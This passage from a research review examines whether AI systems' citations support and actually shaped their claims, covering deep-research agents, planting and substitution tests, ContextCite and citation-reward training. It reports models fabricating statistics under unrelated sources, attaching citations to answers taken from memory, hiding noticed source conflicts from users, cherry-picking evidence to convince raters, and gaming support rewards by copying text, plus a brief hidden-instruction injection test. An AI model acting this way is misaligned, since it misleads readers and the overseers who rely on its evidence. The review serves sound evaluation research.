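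The two audits of Google's overviews show how much the choice of method can affect the results. They were conducted within six months of each other, yet one found support for 89% of claims and the other for 47.1% before correction. Agnoli and colleagues point out that the trending searches were much simpler than their own medical questions, which averaged 44 words, and that Xu and colleagues used a different checker.

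The medical subject alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, although they had only 74 health overviews. Complexity doesn't explain much of it either, since support within the medical audit was 52.2% for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex. But Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation, also using HallOumi, that found support for 67% of statements in overviews, so the choice of questions may still matter a good deal.

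Some of the difference probably comes from which pages counted as evidence. If an overview cites P1 for Spurrier's birth year when only P2 gives it, Xu and colleagues accept the claim as long as P2 appears somewhere in the overview, but Agnoli and colleagues reject it. Agnoli and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a reader who clicks the citation beside a sentence, while Xu and colleagues' result better measures how often Google's model departs from its sources as a whole.

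The models also differ, and these audits cannot show whether citations have improved since 2023. Google's 89% is far above the 51.5% that Liu and colleagues found, but Liu's team required citations for every sentence about the world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic." Measuring progress would require testing old and new systems with the same questions, rules and checker.

### Where citations go wrong in deep research

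An audit of a finished report can count bad citations, but it can't show which stage introduced them. In a deep research system, one agent may read a page, a second may turn several summaries into notes, and a third may write the report from those notes. A mistake at any of these stages can end up in the report.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traces these mistakes by comparing what each agent wrote with what it received. It assumes the received material was correct, so an agent isn't blamed for repeating another agent's error.

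Suppose the agent that writes the final report receives these notes:

> Steve Spurrier coached the 2007 Gamecocks (P1). He was born in 1945 (P2). He won a national championship as a coach.

The last sentence has no citation. From these notes, the agent could make any of four errors:

| Error | Sentence in the report | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Spurrier was born in 1960 (P2). | The notes don't support the year. |
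| Reliance on uncited input | Spurrier won a national championship as a coach (P2). | The notes contain this fact but give no source for it. |
| Uncited output | Spurrier was born in 1945. | The notes cite P2, but the agent dropped the citation. |
| Insufficient citations | The coach of the 2007 Gamecocks was born in 1945 (P2). | The sentence also needs P1. |

To identify the error, a language model works through the following steps:

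1. It copies out every part of the agent's input that bears on the sentence. If these parts don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the parts that had no citation. If the rest no longer supports the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for citations in the agent's own sentence. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the parts of the input whose citations also appear in the sentence. If these aren't enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

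Sentences that pass every step count as correct. Each sentence gets only one label, so a sentence that invents a fact and also lacks a citation counts only as a hallucination.

Hirsch and colleagues compared the method with human judgments of 50 sentences. It matched the human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The two people who first judged each sentence agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The method is therefore good enough to find the weak parts of a system, but small differences between error types don't mean much.

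They applied it to AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026, these were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of expert-written research tasks that Hussain and colleagues also used to test their planner. Hirsch and colleagues ran 20 of the tasks and sampled up to ten sentences or snippets per agent for each task. The table shows how often each kind of agent made a mistake.

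| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy snippets from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarize one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Plan the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Write a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Coordinate the work and assemble the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

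Agents that worked on a single document rarely made mistakes, except in TrajectoryKit, where they still did far better than the other agents. Mistakes were common when agents had to combine several documents. One likely reason is that an agent writing research notes has to match many facts to the right pages, while a summary of a single page has only one possible source.

The strength of the model also seems to matter. MS-Agent uses the small GPT-5 nano to search, GPT-5 mini to write chapters and the full GPT-5 to coordinate. None of the coordinating agent's sampled mistakes were hallucinations, compared with 78% of the chapter-writing agent's. TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, for every task, and most of the mistakes at each stage were hallucinations. However, the systems differ in other ways, and Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap the models while keeping everything else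 the same.

### From the final report back to the error

A mistake in an agent's notes does no harm if the final report never uses it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also started with the unsupported sentences in the finished reports and worked backward. If the four-step test showed that the coordinating agent had made an error, they assigned the error to that agent and stopped. Otherwise, they traced the supporting text to the agent that had written it and tested that agent.

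| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final reports | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Share of errors from the coordinating agent | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Share of all errors that were hallucinations | 31% | 11% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the coordinating agent was responsible for 84.7% of the errors, although it made mistakes less often than the agents that searched and took notes. About 30% of its errors in the final report were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

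Earlier stages may have introduced errors that these shares don't count, because the backward search stops at the first error it finds. Suppose a note-taking agent invents a birth year and adds a citation, and the coordinating agent repeats the year but drops the citation. The search attributes the error to the coordinating agent, because its output is uncited, and misses the invented year. Restoring the citation would expose the invented year but not correct it.

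Nearly all of the errors made by MS-Agent's coordinating agent were citation errors, partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's own notes instead of web pages, leaving readers unable to trace the claims further. TrajectoryKit's fault was more serious: its coordinating agent often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. Its citation recall was 7.1%, yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on RACE, a measure of report quality. Anyone choosing a system by quality scores alone could easily miss this problem.

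Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q separately. One replaced the research notes given to the coordinating agent with snippets copied from the cited pages. The other added an instruction telling the agent not to use information without a citation. They ran each version on 50 English tasks.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
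| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 points without meaningfully lowering report quality. The recall scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so part of the gain could be chance. The larger rise in precision with snippets is more convincing, and it fits the finding that the snippets were much more reliable than the notes.

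The added instruction also changed where the remaining errors came from. The coordinating agent's share fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the note-writing agents' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. There were fewer errors in total, so this larger share doesn't mean that the notes got worse. But about 30% of sentences that needed support still lacked it, so developers will have to improve both the notes and the final writing.

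### Newer models and exact quotations

Newer models have since replaced most of those in these audits. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (November 2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Google's NotebookLM, which was based on Gemini 3.5, on the same 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe.

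For each article, each model had to classify how the authors used the term and provide a supporting quotation with its page number. A program then searched the articles for the quotations. All 100 from GPT-5.6 Sol were exact and on the right page. Claude's 101 were also exact, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations, and fewer than half of the exact ones were on the page it gave.

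The quotations from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude were much more reliable than the models' judgments about the articles. Eighty-four of the articles mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 79% of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude 40%. A quotation can prove that the term appears in an article even when the article is about something else.

The models also wrote reviews of the articles, with instructions to give a source and page for every claim. Two experts found the three reviews largely accurate, but all of them overstated how much the articles agreed. One claimed "absolute consensus," although the prompt told the model not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. NotebookLM's review included only two direct quotations, and both had citation errors. It attributed one to a published article, but the sentence came from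 a referee's comment on the manuscript.

These results suggest that exact quotation is no longer the main difficulty for the best models. But they don't measure how often cited sources support the answers, and the models were given the articles instead of having to find them on the web.

A citation check would have missed one of the errors the experts corrected. A review described the Spanish plume as a layer of warm, moist air. Several of the articles also describe it that way, so a checker could have found support for the claim. But the article that first described the plume defines it as warm, dry air above a moist layer.

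## Whether the model relied on the passage it cites

A support check can confirm that P2 gives Steve Spurrier's birth year as 1945, but it can't show where the model got the year. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited passage is one that the search gave the model.
2. The passage supports the statement.
3. The passage had a causal effect on the statement.

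A post-rationalized citation can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. In the Berlin example, a model can give the same answer and cite the same document whether it read the name of Germany's capital there or already knew it.

Wallat and colleagues make the third condition testable by deriving two predictions from their definition. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited document should either change the statement or make the model rely on something other than that document. Adding irrelevant material to the input also shouldn't affect a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same.

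They also consider a citation unfaithful by design if a separate step adds it after the answer is complete. That is slightly too strong when the model read the passages before answering, because the later step may pick the passage the model used, though only by luck.

### Supporting evidence and contributing evidence

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call evidence corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it helped cause the output. For contributive evidence, they mainly considered texts in a model's training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the same distinction to the text a model reads before it answers.

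A passage can be one without the other, as these examples show:

| Statement | Where it came from | Passage supports it | Passage contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurrier was born in 1945 (P2). | The model read it in P2. | Yes | Yes |
| Spurrier was born in 1945 (P2). | The model remembered it. | Yes | No |
| Spurrier's first season at South Carolina was 2004 (P1). | The model misread P1, which describes 2007 as his third season. | No | Yes |
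| Spurrier won a national championship as a coach (P2). | The model remembered it. | No | No |

A support check accepts the birth year in both cases and rejects the other two statements. It can't show that the wrong season came from a misread passage and that the championship came from the model's memory, and a developer would have to fix those errors differently.

### Planting the answer's words in another passage

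Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant words can attract a citation. For the Gamecocks question, their test would work like this:

1. The model answers from the passages and writes "He was born in 1945 (P2)."
2. A researcher copies a few words of that sentence, such as "was born in 1945," and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite, such as P3, which is about Mark Richt.
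3. The model answers the question again with the altered P3 and the other passages unchanged.
4. The researcher checks whether the sentence now cites P3.

P2 is still available and supports the sentence, while P3 still contains nothing about Spurrier. A model that chooses citations by matching words might switch to P3, but one that cites the passage where it found the year should not.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer. When the planted words were in a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before, it now cited that passage for the statement 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages it had already cited for something else and 12% for random passages. These rates cover only the 63% to 70%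 of cases in which the model repeated its original statement.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure is how often planting words in a passage led the model to cite it under the most favorable conditions, not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are post-rationalized. The model can attach several citations to one statement, so it may have kept the original citation and added the new one. It also writes a complete answer without citations before it writes the cited version, which may make it especially prone to matching words. Wallat and colleagues describe their evidence as limited because they tested one model and had to assume that the planted words didn't change how it reached its answer.

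### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. They always planted the four consecutive words with the most letters. They also added a control, in which the model receives the same passages without the planted words:

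effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The second share is zero for a passage the model hadn't cited. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model gives its original answer again because the researchers had turned off randomness.

The control matters much more for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because they had been cited, so without planting, 100% of answers cited them. The 79% to 90% of answers that cited the altered passage somewhere after planting are therefore not evidence of post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied from, planting moved between 10.6% and 19.7% of those citations.

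In one case, adding four words to a passage changed which source the model cited. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen2.5 model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of citations that moved to a relevant passage the model hadn't cited before.

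| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The other datasets use passages from Wikipedia, while RAGTruth's passages come from the wider web and its answers are longer. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains RAGTruth's lower rates, but a rate measured on one dataset can't be taken as the model's rate in general.

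The agents did no better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse by 3.0 percentage points. This is to be expected, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

However, Khan and Bhuyan's experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, half the original model's rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they were trained to search for themselves. That may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The agents' citations might be better or worse when they can search.

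Khan and Bhuyan raise an objection to the test itself. Planting puts the words in the passage, so a model told to use only the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that one. They didn't check by hand how often this applies. The best reply is that the four planted words are often not evidence for the claim. For example, "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify his part, and the model could still have cited the article that does.

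Even so, a citation that moves doesn't prove that the original one was post-rationalized. The model may have taken 1945 from P2 both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model can answer from memory and still cite the passage that fits best. Khan and Bhuyan's test therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia datasets. The rates measure how easily matching words lead a model to cite the wrong passage, and the share of post-rationalized citations in ordinary answers could be higher or lower.

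### How one model decides to cite

A model's internal workings may help explain why a few words can change a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The model answered each question once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant document. It was instructed to cite the document only if it used it.

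They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. After the word "Kampala," the model can either open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket and calculated

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −6 with the irrelevant one. If copying one part of the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the preference from −6 to −1, that part restores half of the difference, and its score is 5/10.

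The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. Early in its processing, the model connected "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many other components were also involved. Disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single component could restore most of it.

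The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala," was not among the parts that most affected whether it cited a document. One would expect that state to be especially important if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a process running alongside the one that produces the answer may determine whether the model cites. For the sub-question "When was Steve Spurrier born?", a process that matches names could favor any passage that mentions Spurrier, including P1, which doesn't give his birth date.

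This fits the planting results, but it is only a partial explanation. van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model finds its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate. They studied one model and gave it one short document at a time. When they strengthened the same components on HotpotQA, where each question comes with several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components seem to affect citations there too, but the model still failed almost every time, so this result is weak evidence about how better models cite.

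### Changing the fact in the cited passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, change the cited passage, which planting leaves unchanged. To test "He was born in 1945 (P2)," they would replace 1945 with a false year, such as 1971, wherever it appears in the passages, then ask the question again.

- If the model now answers 1971, it took the year from the passages.
- If it still answers 1945, it used parametric memory, because no passage contains that year any longer.
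- If it gives neither year, the case is undecided and they discard it.

They also exclude questions that contain the value, since the model could read it from the question. In November 2026, they reported results for six models, each tested on 800 questions from ASQA.

| Model | Claims that kept the remembered value | Of those, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 |
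| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 |

Altogether, 200 of the 232 remembered claims (86%) had a citation. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited remembered claims about as often as claims they had taken from the passages, so a citation did not show which kind of claim it was attached to. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1866. In another case, it followed the edited passages and wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967.

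Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, perhaps because they have memorized more facts. But models don't always use the facts they have memorized. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the value without any passages. When given a false passage, it still followed the passage in 191 of them and kept the remembered value in the other 29.

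Abbas and colleagues' first measurements were much higher because the program had changed values in the text of the passages but not in their titles. A passage might be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029, so a model that answered 2016 could have read the year in the title. The program counted that answer as coming from memory. They discovered the problem when people labeled a sample of answers without seeing the program's labels. It caused 15 of the 18 disagreements between the people and the program.

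Correcting the titles and dropping questions that contained the value lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, Qwen's rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Any experiment that swaps one fact for another could have the same problem, which always makes models look less faithful than they are.

How often a model relies on memory instead of the passage also depends on the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the remembered value in 5.4% of cases when the prompt had no worked examples, and in 12.6% when it had four. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that eight models followed a contradicting document 95% to 99% of the time when told to answer only from it.

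### Why entailment checks missed the remembered claims

Abbas and colleagues tested whether entailment models could pick out the remembered claims. They measured how often a remembered claim received a lower support score than a claim taken from the passages, when one of each was chosen at random. Four entailment models, applied to the claims of all six answering models, averaged 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

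Abbas and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument is good for ordinary answers.

But it doesn't explain the result of this experiment, in which the researchers removed the true value from every passage. If P2 gives the year as 1971, a good checker should reject the claim that it was 1945. None of the 7-billion-parameter model's 35 remembered claims cited a passage containing the claimed value, yet their support scores averaged 0.329, compared with 0.214 for claims taken from the passages. These entailment models apparently failed to detect a changed number. A better checker could fix that, but it still couldn't detect post-rationalization when the value the model remembers matches the one in the passage.

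### Should a model believe a false source?

If P2 is altered to give Spurrier's birth year as 1971, a model that keeps 1945 may be right. According to P2, he won the Heisman Trophy in 1966, five years before the altered birth year. A careful person would reject the altered date, and a model that rejects it isn't necessarily ignoring its sources.

Abbas and colleagues accept this point, and their own results support it. They varied how far the false date was from the true one and measured how often two of the Qwen models kept the remembered value:

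| Distance from the true date | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models rejected dates more often when they were less plausible. The smallest change gives the fairest estimate of how much the models relied on the passage, because a passage that gives Spurrier's birth year as 1948 is still plausible.

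The best reply to the objection is that it excuses the year but not the citation. "He was born in 1945 (P2)" is wrong about P2 if P2 gives another year. The model could have left out the citation or noted that P2 gives a different year. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 often included such caveats. When passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, its answer repeated the date with citations but added that it looked like an error. Its answers cast doubt on the passages in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total. Abbas and colleagues count these as claims taken from the passages. Leaving these cases out would raise this model's rate of remembered claims from 13.3% to 20.0%.

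Newer models don't always tell the user when a source conflicts with what they learned in training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and two open-weight models on documents with such conflicts. On all but one of the datasets, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases, usually without registering any conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Gemini and the open-weight models often identified the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. In such cases, the citation may be faithful even though the reader isn't told that there was a reason to doubt the source.

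*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes keeping both answers. The model would attach a confidence level to each fact it supplies from memory, and the system would have an explicit setting for how much to trust the passages. A reader could then see that P2 gives 1971 and that the model's answer from memory is 1945.

A harder problem is that the substitution test creates a conflict between passage and memory, which usually agree in ordinary use. A model might take 1945 from the genuine P2 and fall back on memory only when P2 looks wrong. The test would then overstate its reliance on memory. Or the model might write 1945 from memory when nothing contradicts it, but switch to 1971 when P2 gives that date. The test would then wrongly count the original claim as coming from the passage.

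### Deleting passages

Deleting text avoids giving the model false information. In ContextCite, a program removes random sets of sentences from the model's input and records how the probability of the original statement changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

Here p is the probability that the model writes the statement, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributes, and b is a constant. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

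Suppose the probability of "He was born in 1945" is 0.9 whenever the first sentence of P2 is present and 0.3 whenever it is missing, whatever else the program removes. The left side of the formula is 2.2 with that sentence and −0.8 without it, so the sentence gets a weight of about 3. The other sentences get weights of 0.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 random deletions to analyze an input of 98 sentences. They found that the weights predicted the effects of further deletions at least as well as other methods, such as measuring the model's attention to each sentence. They also hid malicious instructions in the input, and in more than 95% of the cases where the model followed them, ContextCite identified those instructions as the most influential text.

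The method is less useful for deciding whether a claim came from memory. If the program deletes P2 and the model still writes 1945 from memory, P2 gets a low weight, even if the model took the year from P2 when the passage was present. P2 also gets a low weight if another passage repeats the date. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with 64 deletions per claim. Its score for distinguishing remembered claims from the others was 0.507, again about the same as chance.

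A more successful method was to remove all the passages and measure how the model's predictions changed at the disputed value itself, such as "1945." It scored 0.79 on average, but it mainly detects whether the model already knew the value, not whether it used that knowledge. It was also too inaccurate for flagging claims to readers, since fewer than half of the flagged claims came from memory even with the model for which it worked best.

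Deletion can still show whether citations matter to an answer as a whole. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested agents that explore a knowledge graph and then cite the entries they used. The main agent visited about 12 entries per question but cited only two. The researchers changed the graph in several ways and reran the agent on 25 questions that the model couldn't answer from memory.

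| Change to the graph | Answers that changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Cited entries removed | 76% | 36% |
| Same number of other items removed at random | 31% | 84% |
| Only cited entries kept | 40% | 68% |
| Visited but uncited entries removed | 32% | 68% |

Removing the cited entries harmed the agent's answers far more than removing random entries did, so the agent needed the material it cited. Terrenzi and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the agent relied on entries it didn't cite. Removing those entries changed about as many answers as random removal did, and accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, a difference of two questions.

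One variant of the agent had to submit its evidence before answering. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 28% when only the cited entries remained, so choosing evidence first didn't produce a complete list of what the agent needed. However, an agent also uses uncited entries to navigate the graph, much as P1 supplies the name needed to find P2.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a similar mismatch for a single question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the right passages, but deleting one of them had little effect, while deleting any one of seven uncited passages noticeably changed the output. The method partly builds in this mismatch, because the program measures changes in the answer's wording and sets its threshold so that about half of the passages count as influential.

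### If the source supports the claim, why does its use matter?

Whether the model relied on the passage it cites mostly doesn't matter for a claim that a reader has checked. A birth certificate confirms a birth year no matter how the person quoting it first learned the year. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it didn't produce.

The better reply is that a model that answers from memory can leave out conflicting evidence. Suppose the search returns P2, which gives 1945, and another passage that gives 1944. A model that starts from 1945 in memory can cite P2 and leave out the other passage. The citation is accurate and will pass a support check, but the reader never learns that the sources disagree. A model that works from the passages can also leave out the disagreement, but it at least has to choose between the two dates.

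Whether the model used the cited passage also matters when sources change. A model might give a drug's recommended dose from its training data and cite the official label. As long as the two agree, every citation passes a support check. If the manufacturer then lowers the dose, the model may continue to give the old one while citing the new label. Support checks run before the change would have given no warning of this. The substitution test, which imitates such a change, could reveal the weakness before the label is updated.

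Finally, a developer who wants to correct a mistake needs to know what caused it. If a model misread P1, clearer passages or a better reading step might help, but neither will remove false information from parametric memory. Worledge and colleagues make a similar point about legal documents. A lawyer needs sources that confirm the text follows local law, but may also need to know which earlier documents the model borrowed from, and the model may never have used the sources that confirm the law.

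## Training models to cite their evidence

Khan and Bhuyan's search agents did not cite more faithfully when trained with rewards only for correct answers. Developers have also tried rewarding the citations themselves. How well this works depends on what the reward measures, because a model can often raise its score without giving readers better evidence.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

For WebGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, find a phrase on a page and quote an extract. The quote command saved the extract along with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model received only the question and its saved extracts, and wrote the answer from those. Nakano and colleagues trained it in four steps:

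1. People used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, each with its references, and chose the better one.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices.
4. The researchers used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning or, alternatively, had WebGPT write up to 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score.

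Keeping the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those from a model trained only to imitate people in 68% of comparisons, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Imitation alone would be unlikely to beat the people it copies, so the model probably learned something extra from the judges' choices.

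The judges saw only the references the model had picked. Nakano and colleagues warned that this encourages a model to cherry-pick evidence that judges will find convincing, and they saw early signs of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They also worried that people would rely too much on its answers because the citations made them look authoritative.

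DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, read pages that a program retrieved by sending the user's question to Google. The model then wrote a claim followed by one quotation. Raters judged whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of two answers. They needed both tests because a claim can be supported by its quotation without answering the question. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and its quotation supported this.

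Before fine-tuning the model, Menick and colleagues prompted it for answers with quotations, and raters picked out about 5,000 good ones. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that were both plausible and supported, trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons, and then applied reinforcement learning. Raters then judged the improved model's answers in another round. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

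| Method | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, trained on good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| One answer, with reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 64, trained on good examples | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Best of 64 or 16, with reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 66.9% |

GopherCite's best scores are 80% and 67%, on only 115 and 121 questions. When it said "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, the figures for the rest rose above 90% and 80%. The improvement came from using the reward model to filter out answers that were likely to be bad, not from better answers.

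On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, support from a quotation was not a reliable sign that an answer was true. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer is hard to support here, since few pages state that the drink doesn't make wings grow. A single quotation also can't support a claim that needs several sources, and it may leave out contrary evidence. The reward model couldn't detect such omissions because it received only the quotation, not the rest of the page.

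### What a reward can measure

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most newer systems calculate the reward automatically. They have four main options.

| What earns the reward | Behavior it encourages | What it doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | Finding or remembering the answer | The citations |
| Support, as scored by a judge | Writing statements that the cited text clearly backs | Whether the answer is complete, and whether the model used the text |
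| A match with a reference citation | Finding the source that a person chose | Whether that source supports the claim, and whether another would do as well |
| A change in the answer's probability when the cited text is removed or kept alone | Citing text that affects what the model writes | Whether the model understood the text correctly |

Suppose a model has memorized Steve Spurrier's birth year and writes "He was born in 1945 (P1)." If the reward depends only on the answer being correct, the model receives full reward. A judge should reject the citation because P1 contains no birth date, and the citation should also fail a comparison with a reference citation to P2. Removing P1 would barely change the probability of "1945," so a reward based on that change would be low too.

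Two experiments show that rewarding correct answers does little to improve citations. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells they used. Removing the reward for supported reasoning lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's support score from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answer F1 rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635. The cells it cited still existed but were essentially random. In *EvidenceRL* (2026), a small Llama model trained to make correct medical diagnoses scored 0.564 for support and 0.575 for diagnostic F1. Adding a reward for support raised the support score to 0.770 and lowered F1 to 0.545. The small loss of accuracy seems worth accepting if doctors are going to check the evidence.

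### Rewarding support can reward copying

A judge rarely rejects a sentence copied from the passages, so a model can earn a higher reward by copying more. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write the share of supported sentences in an answer as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, s_c is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of sentences it copies. If s_a is 0.90 and s_c is 0.98, an answer that is half copied scores 0.94 and one that is entirely copied scores 0.98. The model gains four points without becoming any better at writing supported sentences.

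They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on this reward with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives results on ASQA, including those from two attempts to prevent copying. The last column is the share of expected short answers that the model included.

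| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
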